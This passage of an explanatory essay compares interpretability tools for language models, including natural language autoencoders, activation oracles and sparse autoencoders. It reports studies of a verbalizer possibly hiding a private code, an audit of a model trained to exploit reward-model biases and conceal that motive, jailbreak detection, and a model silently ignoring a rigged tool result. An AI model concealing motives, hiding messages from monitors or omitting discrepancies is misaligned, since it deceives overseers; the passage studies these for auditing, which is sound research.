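In early experiments, some NLAs that started as plain copies of the target model began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The team therefore added a warm start, an initial stage of supervised training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of text snippets. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically gave a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.3–0.4, about half of the 0.6–0.8 reached after reinforcement learning.

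Claude wrote these summaries without seeing any activations, so they are guesses based on the text, like many of the answers used to train oracles. Claude was prompted to list the four or five features that a language model would find most important for predicting the next words, and to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'". The prompt suggests ten types of feature, including unclosed brackets, genre and the momentum of a story, and the last feature listed had to describe the very end of the text. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing and that the style was that of a formal chronicle.

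Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Some effects are easy to see. The verbalizer's descriptions keep the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries throughout reinforcement learning. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, noticed that the NLAs for open models describe the token itself in the last paragraph and the wider context in the earlier ones. This probably comes from the instruction about the last feature.

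The style lasts partly because the designers add a penalty during reinforcement learning based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the penalty compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer can still change what it writes, but the further its probabilities move from those starting values, the more the reconstruction has to improve to offset the penalty.

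The designers also make more routine choices. They usually read from a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model, although in one investigation only an NLA trained near the midpoint produced explanations that mentioned the model's hidden motive. They also multiply the activation by a fixed number before giving it to the verbalizer, and the results are sensitive to this number. In informal experiments, a learned transformation worked slightly better, and the team tentatively recommends it. The team began taking a logarithm of the reward because a few activations in Gemma were extremely long. It later solved that problem by scaling all activations to length 1, but kept the logarithm. Removing the logarithm seems to improve the writing.

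Sutton would recommend replacing a hand-set number with a learned transformation. The warm start differs from his examples, in which researchers built in knowledge to get a better score and computation eventually got a better score without it. Here, computation could already raise the score without the warm start, but the resulting text was useless. The designers added human-like language because reconstruction is only a proxy for what they want. More computation can't make this kind of built-in knowledge unnecessary unless the objective also changes.

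### Private codes and copied text

The verbalizer could encode information in fluent text in a way that only the reconstructor can interpret, for example through the order of its paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Cutting them to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered FVE much more, but these changes also remove content.

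In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) independently tested one released NLA and reached the same conclusion. When an uninvolved model reworded the descriptions, the resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. The NLAs tested so far therefore seem unlikely to use a private code, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimization would probably produce one.

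The verbalizer could also succeed through text inversion, by copying out the text that the target model read. It does sometimes quote whole sentences. The training texts are longer than 500 tokens, so it can't copy everything, but it can still copy the last few hundred tokens, which may be the most useful. Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and found that the outputs were usually guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

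Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide evidence that NLAs do more than copy the input text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself. A verbalizer that merely repeated the text would be unlikely to improve accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model could find the information there. The NLA apparently made explicit information that Qwen represented but couldn't report.

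### Identifying an activation without describing it truthfully

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract and check the claims in NLA descriptions that the input text could confirm or refute. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training even though reconstruction improved. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. On the passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

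The reconstructor is only weakly useful for checking claims. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Denamganaï attributes this to training, which compares each description with one activation and never requires the NLA to rule out a similar but false description. To test this, he used the NLA's own reconstructor to choose between descriptions. It chose the correct description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it chose the correct description over versions with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

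The test covers one NLA and few examples. It also treats the NLA's original description as true, although that description may contain errors, which could lower the score. Still, the result fits Šekrst and Geld's more general objection that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. Good reconstruction was similarly weak evidence for SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial activations.

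Better evidence comes from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to Claude's activation. With a strong enough edit, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

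In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description made Claude more likely to follow the user's request instead of a scoring rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment shows that the described content can affect the output, but not what kind of state the model was in.

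Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a new term to the objective in a short final phase of training. It rewarded claims that a language model judged verifiably true and penalized those it judged verifiably false. This improved accuracy substantially, but when they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, like the answers of the early oracles. The judge can check only claims that the text confirms or contradicts, so the reward doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be truthful about the target model's own reasoning.

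### Predicting text from a list of concepts

The predictive concept decoder (PCD), from the research lab Transluce, keeps an SAE's sparse code but isn't trained to reconstruct the activation. Its encoder is almost the same as that of a TopK SAE. For each token, it scores 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. The decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives these concepts and a question, but not the original activation, and writes an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

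Huang and colleagues train the system in two stages. In the first, they split 48 tokens of web text into three equal parts. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the first two parts. The encoder turns the activations from the middle part into concepts, and the decoder uses these concepts to predict the last part. Because the concepts' strengths are numbers, backpropagation can adjust the encoder and decoder together, so this method doesn't need reinforcement learning. Like an oracle's context prediction, it also doesn't need labels.

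In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. The answers are better supported than those for the original activation oracles because a dialogue is included in the dataset only if the target model answered several questions consistently with the assumption. This is still indirect evidence about the model's internal state, but it comes from the model's behaviour and not just from the text.

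In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts became permanently inactive, so Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that pushes inactive concepts towards activations they nearly respond to. This kept over 90% of all concepts in use. They adapted the idea from work on SAEs.

Despite its bottleneck, the PCD answered questions about gender and age about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that received the full activations, once the PCD had trained on at least 36 million tokens. Neither had seen such questions in the second stage. A version of the PCD with a fixed encoder from an ordinary SAE did poorly. Since both encoders produce sparse codes, the difference must come from how they were trained. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well isn't necessarily good for answering questions.

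The ordinary SAE did better at a different task. Huang and colleagues added a vector for a concept, such as oceans or denim, to the target model's activations, and checked the labels of the 16 best-matching directions in each dictionary. The SAE's labels were directly relevant more often than the PCD's. They conclude that an ordinary SAE may still be the best dictionary for studying activations.

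The PCD was also useful for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. When the prompt hid the request in a story about a dream, the PCD's output mentioned the harmful action half the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. For another kind of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the PCD's score, so the 16 concepts evidently left out important information. Without its bottleneck, the PCD has the same architecture as the LatentQA verbalizer, but on average it still did better on jailbreaks. Training with a narrow bottleneck seems to have made the decoder better at using activations, even after the bottleneck was removed.

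An answer from a PCD can be traced to a short list of concepts, which makes it easier to check than an oracle's answer. When the target model refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept with a label about legal contexts was among the most active. The same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on many unrelated prompts, which would weaken this evidence for the decoder's answer.

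The concepts can also be hard for people to interpret. In one example, the decoder had to infer that the target model assumed the user was male. The relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which may well help the decoder infer gender but could easily mislead a person reading the list. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training makes the concepts legible to the decoder, which is only a very rough stand-in for a human.

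The sparse list's appeal is that people can inspect it, though *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests that logical formulas could one day replace it. Sparsity in an SAE is a hypothesis about how the target model works, but in a PCD it is mainly a requirement on how the system reports its findings, so it could be useful even if the hypothesis is false.

### Training sparse autoencoders on the target model's output

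Researchers had already changed the SAE's objective without adding a verbalizer. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that squared error measures the wrong thing, because a large part of an activation may hardly affect what the model does.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. If an SAE can recover only one of the numbers, its squared error is 1 when it outputs (3, 0) and 9 when it outputs (0, 1). Ordinary training therefore pushes the SAE toward (3, 0), although only (0, 1) would leave the target model's output unchanged.

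An end-to-end SAE avoids this by putting its reconstruction back into the target model and letting the remaining layers run. Its loss is

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ zᵢ

where y is the target model's original set of probabilities for the next token, ŷ is the set it produces from the reconstruction, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The target model's weights stay fixed. Braun and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the activations in all later layers close to their original values. They compared three SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small that harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts:

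| What training compares | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs. In the version that also matched later activations, the latents were at least as interpretable. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but this doesn't seem to explain the gain, since giving the ordinary SAE twice as much text or a larger dictionary made no noticeable difference. As in computer vision, a learned dictionary improved when its training objective was closer to the task.

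A model can reach the same output in different ways, so an SAE trained only to match the output may change the computation that leads to it. The SAE trained this way reconstructed later activations much worse than the ordinary SAE did, which suggests that the computation did change. Its latents also varied with the random seed. Adding the later activations to the loss largely fixed the poor reconstruction but required a few more active latents.

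Later work suggests that an SAE doesn't need end-to-end training from the start. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) first trains an SAE on reconstruction, then briefly trains it on reconstruction and output together. This gave slightly larger gains than full end-to-end training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adjusts the target model to suit the SAE, although the SAE then describes a slightly altered version of the original model.

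End-to-end SAEs are trained with a loss that rewards latents for preserving the target model's behaviour, whether or not anyone can understand them. An explainer still has to label the latents afterwards. But if "learned" means trained on what a model does, an SAE can qualify without changing its linear dictionary, so that definition doesn't separate SAEs from learned methods.

### How much each bottleneck can carry

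One way to compare the bottlenecks is to count the different messages each can carry. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, 50 of them active, identifying one latent takes 16 bits, so listing the 50 active ones in order takes 800. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂(50!), or about 214 bits, and leaves about 586. Recording each active latent's strength at 8 bits would add 400, for a total of about 986.

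The amount of information a text can carry depends on whether it has to be readable. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so an arbitrary string of 500 tokens can carry about 7,800 bits. Fluent English carries less because it is far more predictable. Braun and colleagues report that GPT-2 small has an average prediction loss of 3.139 on web text, which is about 4.5 bits per token, or 2,300 bits for 500 tokens. A stronger model would predict the text better and give a lower figure.

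| Bottleneck | Approximate capacity | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE: 50 of 65,536 latents | 586 bits, plus strengths | An activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list |
| PCD: 16 of 32,768 concepts | 196 bits per token, plus strengths | A few concepts per token are enough to predict text and answer questions |
| NLA: 500 tokens of any kind | 7,800 bits | The reconstructor can decode the string, whether or not people can |
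| NLA: 500 tokens of fluent English | At most about 2,300 bits | A few paragraphs can express what matters in the activation |

The two figures for text differ by about 5,500 bits, which the verbalizer could use for a private code. The warm start and the KL penalty prevent it from using most of those bits, which makes the text readable but gives up capacity that could improve the reconstruction. An end-to-end SAE has the same capacity as an ordinary one but uses it for whatever affects the output.

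These figures are upper limits on how much a description can convey about an activation. Some of an NLA's text is false or repetitive, and *Why wouldn’t the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating*, an informal forum post, mentions a finding that the descriptions can be shorter without harming reconstruction. Greater capacity also doesn't guarantee better reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE for Gemma used about 160 of 73,728 latents, which takes roughly 1,640 bits to specify, plus more for their strengths. It reached an FVE of 0.85, above the 0.6–0.8 of Anthropic's NLAs. This comparison is rough because the target models differ, but it suggests that English is an inefficient way to specify a vector.

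An English sentence can also state who bit whom, which a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show unless the dictionary happens to have a latent for that exact situation. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about their own concept lists, and propose a bottleneck that can express relations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in tests with word analogies, NLAs make some use of how language combines smaller meanings into larger ones.

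However, the verbalizer may be unable to put some of the information in an activation into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that might be unable to describe its hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even though other tools can detect it. An SAE can have a latent for such a trigger before anyone has a name for it.

The two forms of description can also support each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA descriptions and the SAE features active on the same text, though the descriptions were often more specific. When Lin and Chanin gave an NLA's verbalizer an SAE latent's direction instead of an activation, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label without any example texts. They stress that this was an informal experiment and that they don't know why it works. In the reverse test, the reconstructor turned existing labels into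 vectors, but these almost never resembled the latents' directions.

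## Which methods improve with more compute, and at what

Sutton's lesson is about what happens to methods as computation gets cheaper, so the argument depends on how much SAEs and verbalizers improve with more computation, not how good they are now. A method can get better at its training objective, such as rebuilding an activation, or become more useful for detecting a concept, changing a model's behaviour or finding out why the model went wrong. For a chess program these are the same, because it searches for winning moves and its owners want it to win. SAEs and verbalizers are trained on proxy objectives, so they can get better at the objective without becoming more useful.

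### Progress on the training objective

Gao and colleagues, whose largest SAE had 16 million latents, found that reconstruction error falls along a power law as SAEs grow. Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error by roughly the same percentage, so researchers can train a few small SAEs and predict the error of a much larger one. By this measure, SAEs improve with more compute, which is the property Sutton looks for in a method.

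The error can also fall along a power law when an SAE's extra latents represent no new concepts. Suppose a target model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If eight latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, the nearest one is never more than 22.5 degrees from the activation. When the angle between them is θ, the best reconstruction has a squared error of sin²θ, which averages 0.050 around the circle. The average is 0.013 with 16 latents and 0.003 with 32. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter but only divides the same concept more finely. The curved concepts that Bhalla and colleagues discuss could use up some of a real SAE's width in the same way, leaving fewer latents for rare concepts.

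NLAs follow a different curve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs' reconstruction score, FVE, grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, adding another 0.1 takes until step 10,000. The curve has to flatten because the score can't exceed 1. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors.

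Both methods reconstruct better with more compute, with diminishing returns, but neither curve shows that the tool becomes more useful. A higher FVE may not even mean that one NLA is more informative than another. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, but it did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions reveal. This is only weak evidence, because the target models and training budgets also differed.

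### Sparse autoencoders and known concepts

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its output. For example, Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in all its responses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at steering and at detecting concepts.

AxBench tested methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels of SAE latents. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept, as well as misleading texts that used a related word in another sense. The detection test measured how well each method identified the texts that contained the concept. The steering test measured how well each method made Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three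 ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that repeated the concept but ignored the instruction scored zero.

The competing methods were mostly simple. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. The average scores were:

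| Method | Detection (AUROC, guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

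The latent whose label matched a concept was a poor detector of it, even though every concept came from a latent's label, which should have favoured SAEs. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a latent instead, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often contained a latent that tracked the concept, but it wasn't the one with the matching label. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss abstract ideas, are partly to blame for the SAEs' results. However, better choices of latent didn't help with steering, and counting words detected the concepts almost as well as the best latents did.

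AxBench also gives a little evidence about scale. Prompting scored about 0.71 for steering the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.07 for the 9-billion-parameter one, because a larger model is better at following instructions. SAE steering scored about 0.16 on both, and SAE detection fell from 0.75 on the smaller model to 0.65 on the larger. These results suggest that prompting improves with a better target model while SAEs don't, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

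Results like these made SAEs less popular. Peng and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority in response to the negative findings. In the undated opinion piece *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga writes that the team moved on to probes, calls the wider loss of interest an overcorrection, and suspects that some of the bad results reflect poor automatic labelling.

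In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) kept Google's existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and replaced the labels, which tests that suspicion. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for tags that this share predicted well. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

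On several forums, steering with these latents scored close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reports for LoRA on the same model. Randomly chosen latents with their usual labels did about as badly as in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but most of its lead disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept.

The comparison favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen picked the best matches from 131,000 latents, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts without checking whether the SAE represented them well. Prompting also scored higher on the forum tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests the tags were easier. AxBench's method of setting steering strength probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

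Even so, the study shows that an SAE can contain directions that steer a model well but that automatic labelling misses. The improvement came from tags written by people, while the SAEs stayed the same. Both studies used ready-made SAEs, so they can't show whether training larger ones would make them more useful.

### Discovery as a different test

Peng and colleagues would judge SAEs by the unknown concepts they reveal, since prompts and probes already work well for known ones. In one of their examples, Movva and colleagues start with news headlines and a measure of how much readers engaged with each. They train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines and look for latents that predict engagement. The SAE's concepts include protests and "how to" questions, which nobody had to think of beforehand.

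This explains why SAEs can do badly on AxBench and still be useful, but it doesn't show that researchers discover more with larger SAEs. A wider dictionary can hold more concepts, but some of the extra latents may only split familiar ones, as in the example of the circle. Testing this would require counting how many new concepts researchers find and confirm as the dictionary grows, which is much harder than measuring reconstruction error.

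NLAs also compete with SAEs for this role, because they describe an activation without needing a specific question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model represented the user as a likely native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They doubt anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

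### Verbalizers with more data and more training

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether activation oracles improve as the training data grows and becomes more varied. For Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, they compared the untrained model with oracles trained on system-prompt questions, on these plus classification questions, and on the full mixture, which adds context prediction. The full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the other two it was within the margin of error of the best.

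One test, PersonaQA, rules out text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of 100 fictional people, after shuffling the attributes so that a person's name didn't predict the others. An Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and like cricket. The target model then processed only "My name is Ahmed Hassan", and the oracle had to name his favourite food or sport from the activations. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but all versions of the oracle there scored within the margin of error of one another, so the extra data made no clear difference.

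The low scores may be partly due to how the target models stored the facts. The models answered more than 80% of open questions about the biographies correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. If a model can use a fact only when the question has a familiar format, its activations may not contain that fact in a form an oracle can read.

Each more varied mixture also contained more examples, so Karvonen and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen3-8B. Of two mixtures with 400,000 examples each, the one that included context prediction did better on most measures, even though it contained fewer questions with labelled answers. Increasing the full mixture to a million examples improved the results further. Variety and quantity both help, but a 2.5-fold increase on one model is too small to show how quickly the gains shrink or where they stop.

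More varied data didn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training oracles to interpret SAE latents. They spent about $1,000 on labels for about 45,000 latents and turned the labels into 180,000 yes-or-no questions. The oracles got better at describing latents and at some classification tasks, but their results on the auditing tests barely improved and sometimes got slightly worse, so the team left this data out. Researchers still had to work out which tasks were worth adding, as Bauer and colleagues did when they rewrote the training questions.

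Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs throughout training, using five tests where they knew what information to expect in the activations. Scores rose on all three target models, but some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so it was already doing well after its warm start on Claude's summaries. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activations at that layer, or may be hard to put into words. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores show progress within a training run, not an advantage over simpler methods.

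Later versions give users more information, but the writing got steadily worse and the share of false claims didn't fall, so users still can't trust the details.

If NLA training teaches a general skill of reading activations, an NLA verbalizer should be a good starting point for an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning verbalizers from four points in NLA training to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' dataset. All four beat an oracle that started from plain Opus 4.6. But longer NLA training didn't steadily improve the oracles. The version that had completed only the warm start, in which the verbalizer imitates text written by another model, sometimes beat versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the warm start.

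They compared these oracles with ones that had first learned to reproduce the text before an activation, a simpler task similar to context prediction. The simpler training often worked about as well and took less compute. In one test, though, more of it made the oracles better at the training task but worse at answering questions. After training on two or three million passages, they ignored the question and tried to recite the preceding text.

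Rephrasing a question could also raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%, more than all of NLA training added on the classification test. Small differences between training runs therefore mean little unless each question is tested in several wordings.

### An audit with both tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs and SAEs on the same task. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

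An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated this model. The agent could question the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. A run succeeded only if the agent's report showed that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Reporting a biased behavior, such as putting chocolate in omelettes, wasn't enough.

Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd habits, and the NLA's description of the response mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the first part, because they quickly found the Oxford documents without it. The SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. It had latents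 for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is good evidence that an NLA can be more useful than an SAE for such an investigation, but the conditions favoured the NLA. Both tools were trained on general data that didn't mention the Oxford study, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. An SAE starts without that information. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the misaligned model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents. In that case, the SAE lacked relevant data, and more training on general text might not have helped.

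Starting an NLA from the model under investigation is reasonable, since an auditor of a real model could do the same. But as with oracles that start as copies of the target model, the explanation may come from the NLA's own memory rather than from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor if the explanation is right, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment.

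The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied both tools to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs on a later layer didn't reveal the connecting idea. An auditor who didn't already know what to look for might have picked the wrong layer. The test also involved only one misaligned model, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

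In one of Karvonen and colleagues' secret-keeping tests, an activation oracle also beat the best earlier interpretability method, which used an SAE. The target model in that test had learned to assume that the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. But oracles don't always beat asking the target model directly. In an informal test, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were wrong, and asking Qwen follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well.

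### What the tools cost

Neither comparison gave the two methods equal computation. The available training costs cover different models and stages:

| Tool | Target model | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 hours on one H100 |
| Activation oracle | Gemma-2-9B | 12 hours on one H100 |
| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 processor-hours on H200s |
| NLA, reinforcement learning only | Gemma-3-27B | 576 processor-hours on H100s |

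The NLA took far longer to train than the oracles, even without counting its warm start, because each training step requires writing several descriptions and updating two language models. SAEs can also take a lot of compute. Google's researchers report that Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that AxBench used, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, although it covers many layers and sizes. Anyone trying to match compute across the methods would also have to decide whether to count the training of the verbalizer's starting model.

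If users already know which concepts they want, a third option, training a labelled dictionary, is cheaper than either. Wu and colleagues trained such dictionaries for 16,000 concepts, using about 216 generated examples per concept. Each example cost them less than $0.00006, so the data for a dictionary of this size would cost about $200 at most. A user can add a concept later without retraining the rest.

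Once trained, an SAE takes much less compute to run than an NLA. The encoder of Korznikov and colleagues' SAE for Gemma-2-2B has about 170 million weights, and processing one activation takes about one multiplication per weight. An NLA for the same model would write about 500 tokens, each requiring roughly one multiplication for each of the model's 2 billion parameters. That is about a trillion multiplications, nearly 6,000 times as many as the SAE's encoder needs. An oracle's short answers take less compute than an NLA's descriptions, but even a single token requires more than ten times as many multiplications as the encoder.

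This limits what people can do with NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even at that length, an NLA would have to generate some five million tokens of text. They also rule out running an NLA on every token while a model trains, which might be feasible with SAEs or probes. Cheaper computation will raise these limits, but the models and transcripts people want to examine are likely to grow too.

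Researchers can use NLAs to propose explanations and SAEs to check them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced how SAE features influenced the output. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had been active since Claude read the question and had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

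## Which distinction the bitter-lesson argument needs

For "hand-engineered" to count against SAEs, the term has to apply to SAEs but not to verbalizers. It also has to describe a property that makes methods fall behind as computation gets cheaper. Otherwise Sutton's examples give no reason to expect verbalizers to outperform SAEs.

Five methods make good test cases for any such line: an SAE with an explainer, an activation oracle, an NLA, a PCD and manual circuit analysis, in which researchers trace the parts of a network behind one behaviour. Manual circuit analysis has the strongest claim of any interpretability method to be called hand-engineered. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, recalls a well-known case from 2022, in which researchers traced how a network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right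 name. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between tokens, and it left the network's other main components unexplained.

### Fitted or set by hand

The most literal distinction is between parameters that people set and parameters that training fits. Vision researchers drew it when they contrasted HOG's fixed formula with a learned dictionary. In circuit analysis, people decide which attention heads belong in the explanation, while in the other four methods training sets the parameters. For example, a PCD's encoder starts from random directions, as an SAE does, and training fits about 270 million weights in the encoder and the layer that passes its concepts to the decoder.

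This distinction separates circuit analysis from the other methods and leaves SAEs among the learned ones. Relying on prompts written by people doesn't set SAEs apart from NLAs, because people write the explainer's prompt and also wrote the prompt used to generate the summaries that NLAs learn from in their warm start.

### Few assumptions or many

An SAE's designers fix at least eight things before training, from the linear decoder to the training text, and an oracle's designers fix about as many. The complaint may be that SAEs contain more built-in assumptions, but these counts don't support it. The exact numbers mean little, since anyone can split one assumption into three.

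A PCD includes most of the items on both lists. Huang and colleagues design a sparse linear encoder and choose the layers to read from and write to, the length of each text segment, and a dataset of 80 user attributes to ask about. By a simple count, a PCD has more assumptions than the SAE it is supposed to improve on, even though it was built in the spirit of the bitter lesson.

Weighing assumptions by whether training can work around them is more reasonable, but it separates the oracle from the other trained methods, which isn't the distinction the argument needs. An oracle can adapt to activations that arrive at an unusual layer. An SAE can only output a sum of directions, but a PCD's decoder also receives only a sum of directions, and an NLA has to fit everything into a few hundred words.

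Even among SAEs, the designer's choice of assumptions matters because it affects which concepts an SAE can find. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* adds that the usual comparison of reconstruction against sparsity doesn't show which concepts an SAE has missed.

### Trained on a proxy or on the task

In vision, networks trained directly on the task overtook features trained on something else. SAEs train on a proxy, reconstruction, so this distinction groups them with the features that were overtaken. NLAs also train on reconstruction, so the same applies to them, which is a problem for the argument.

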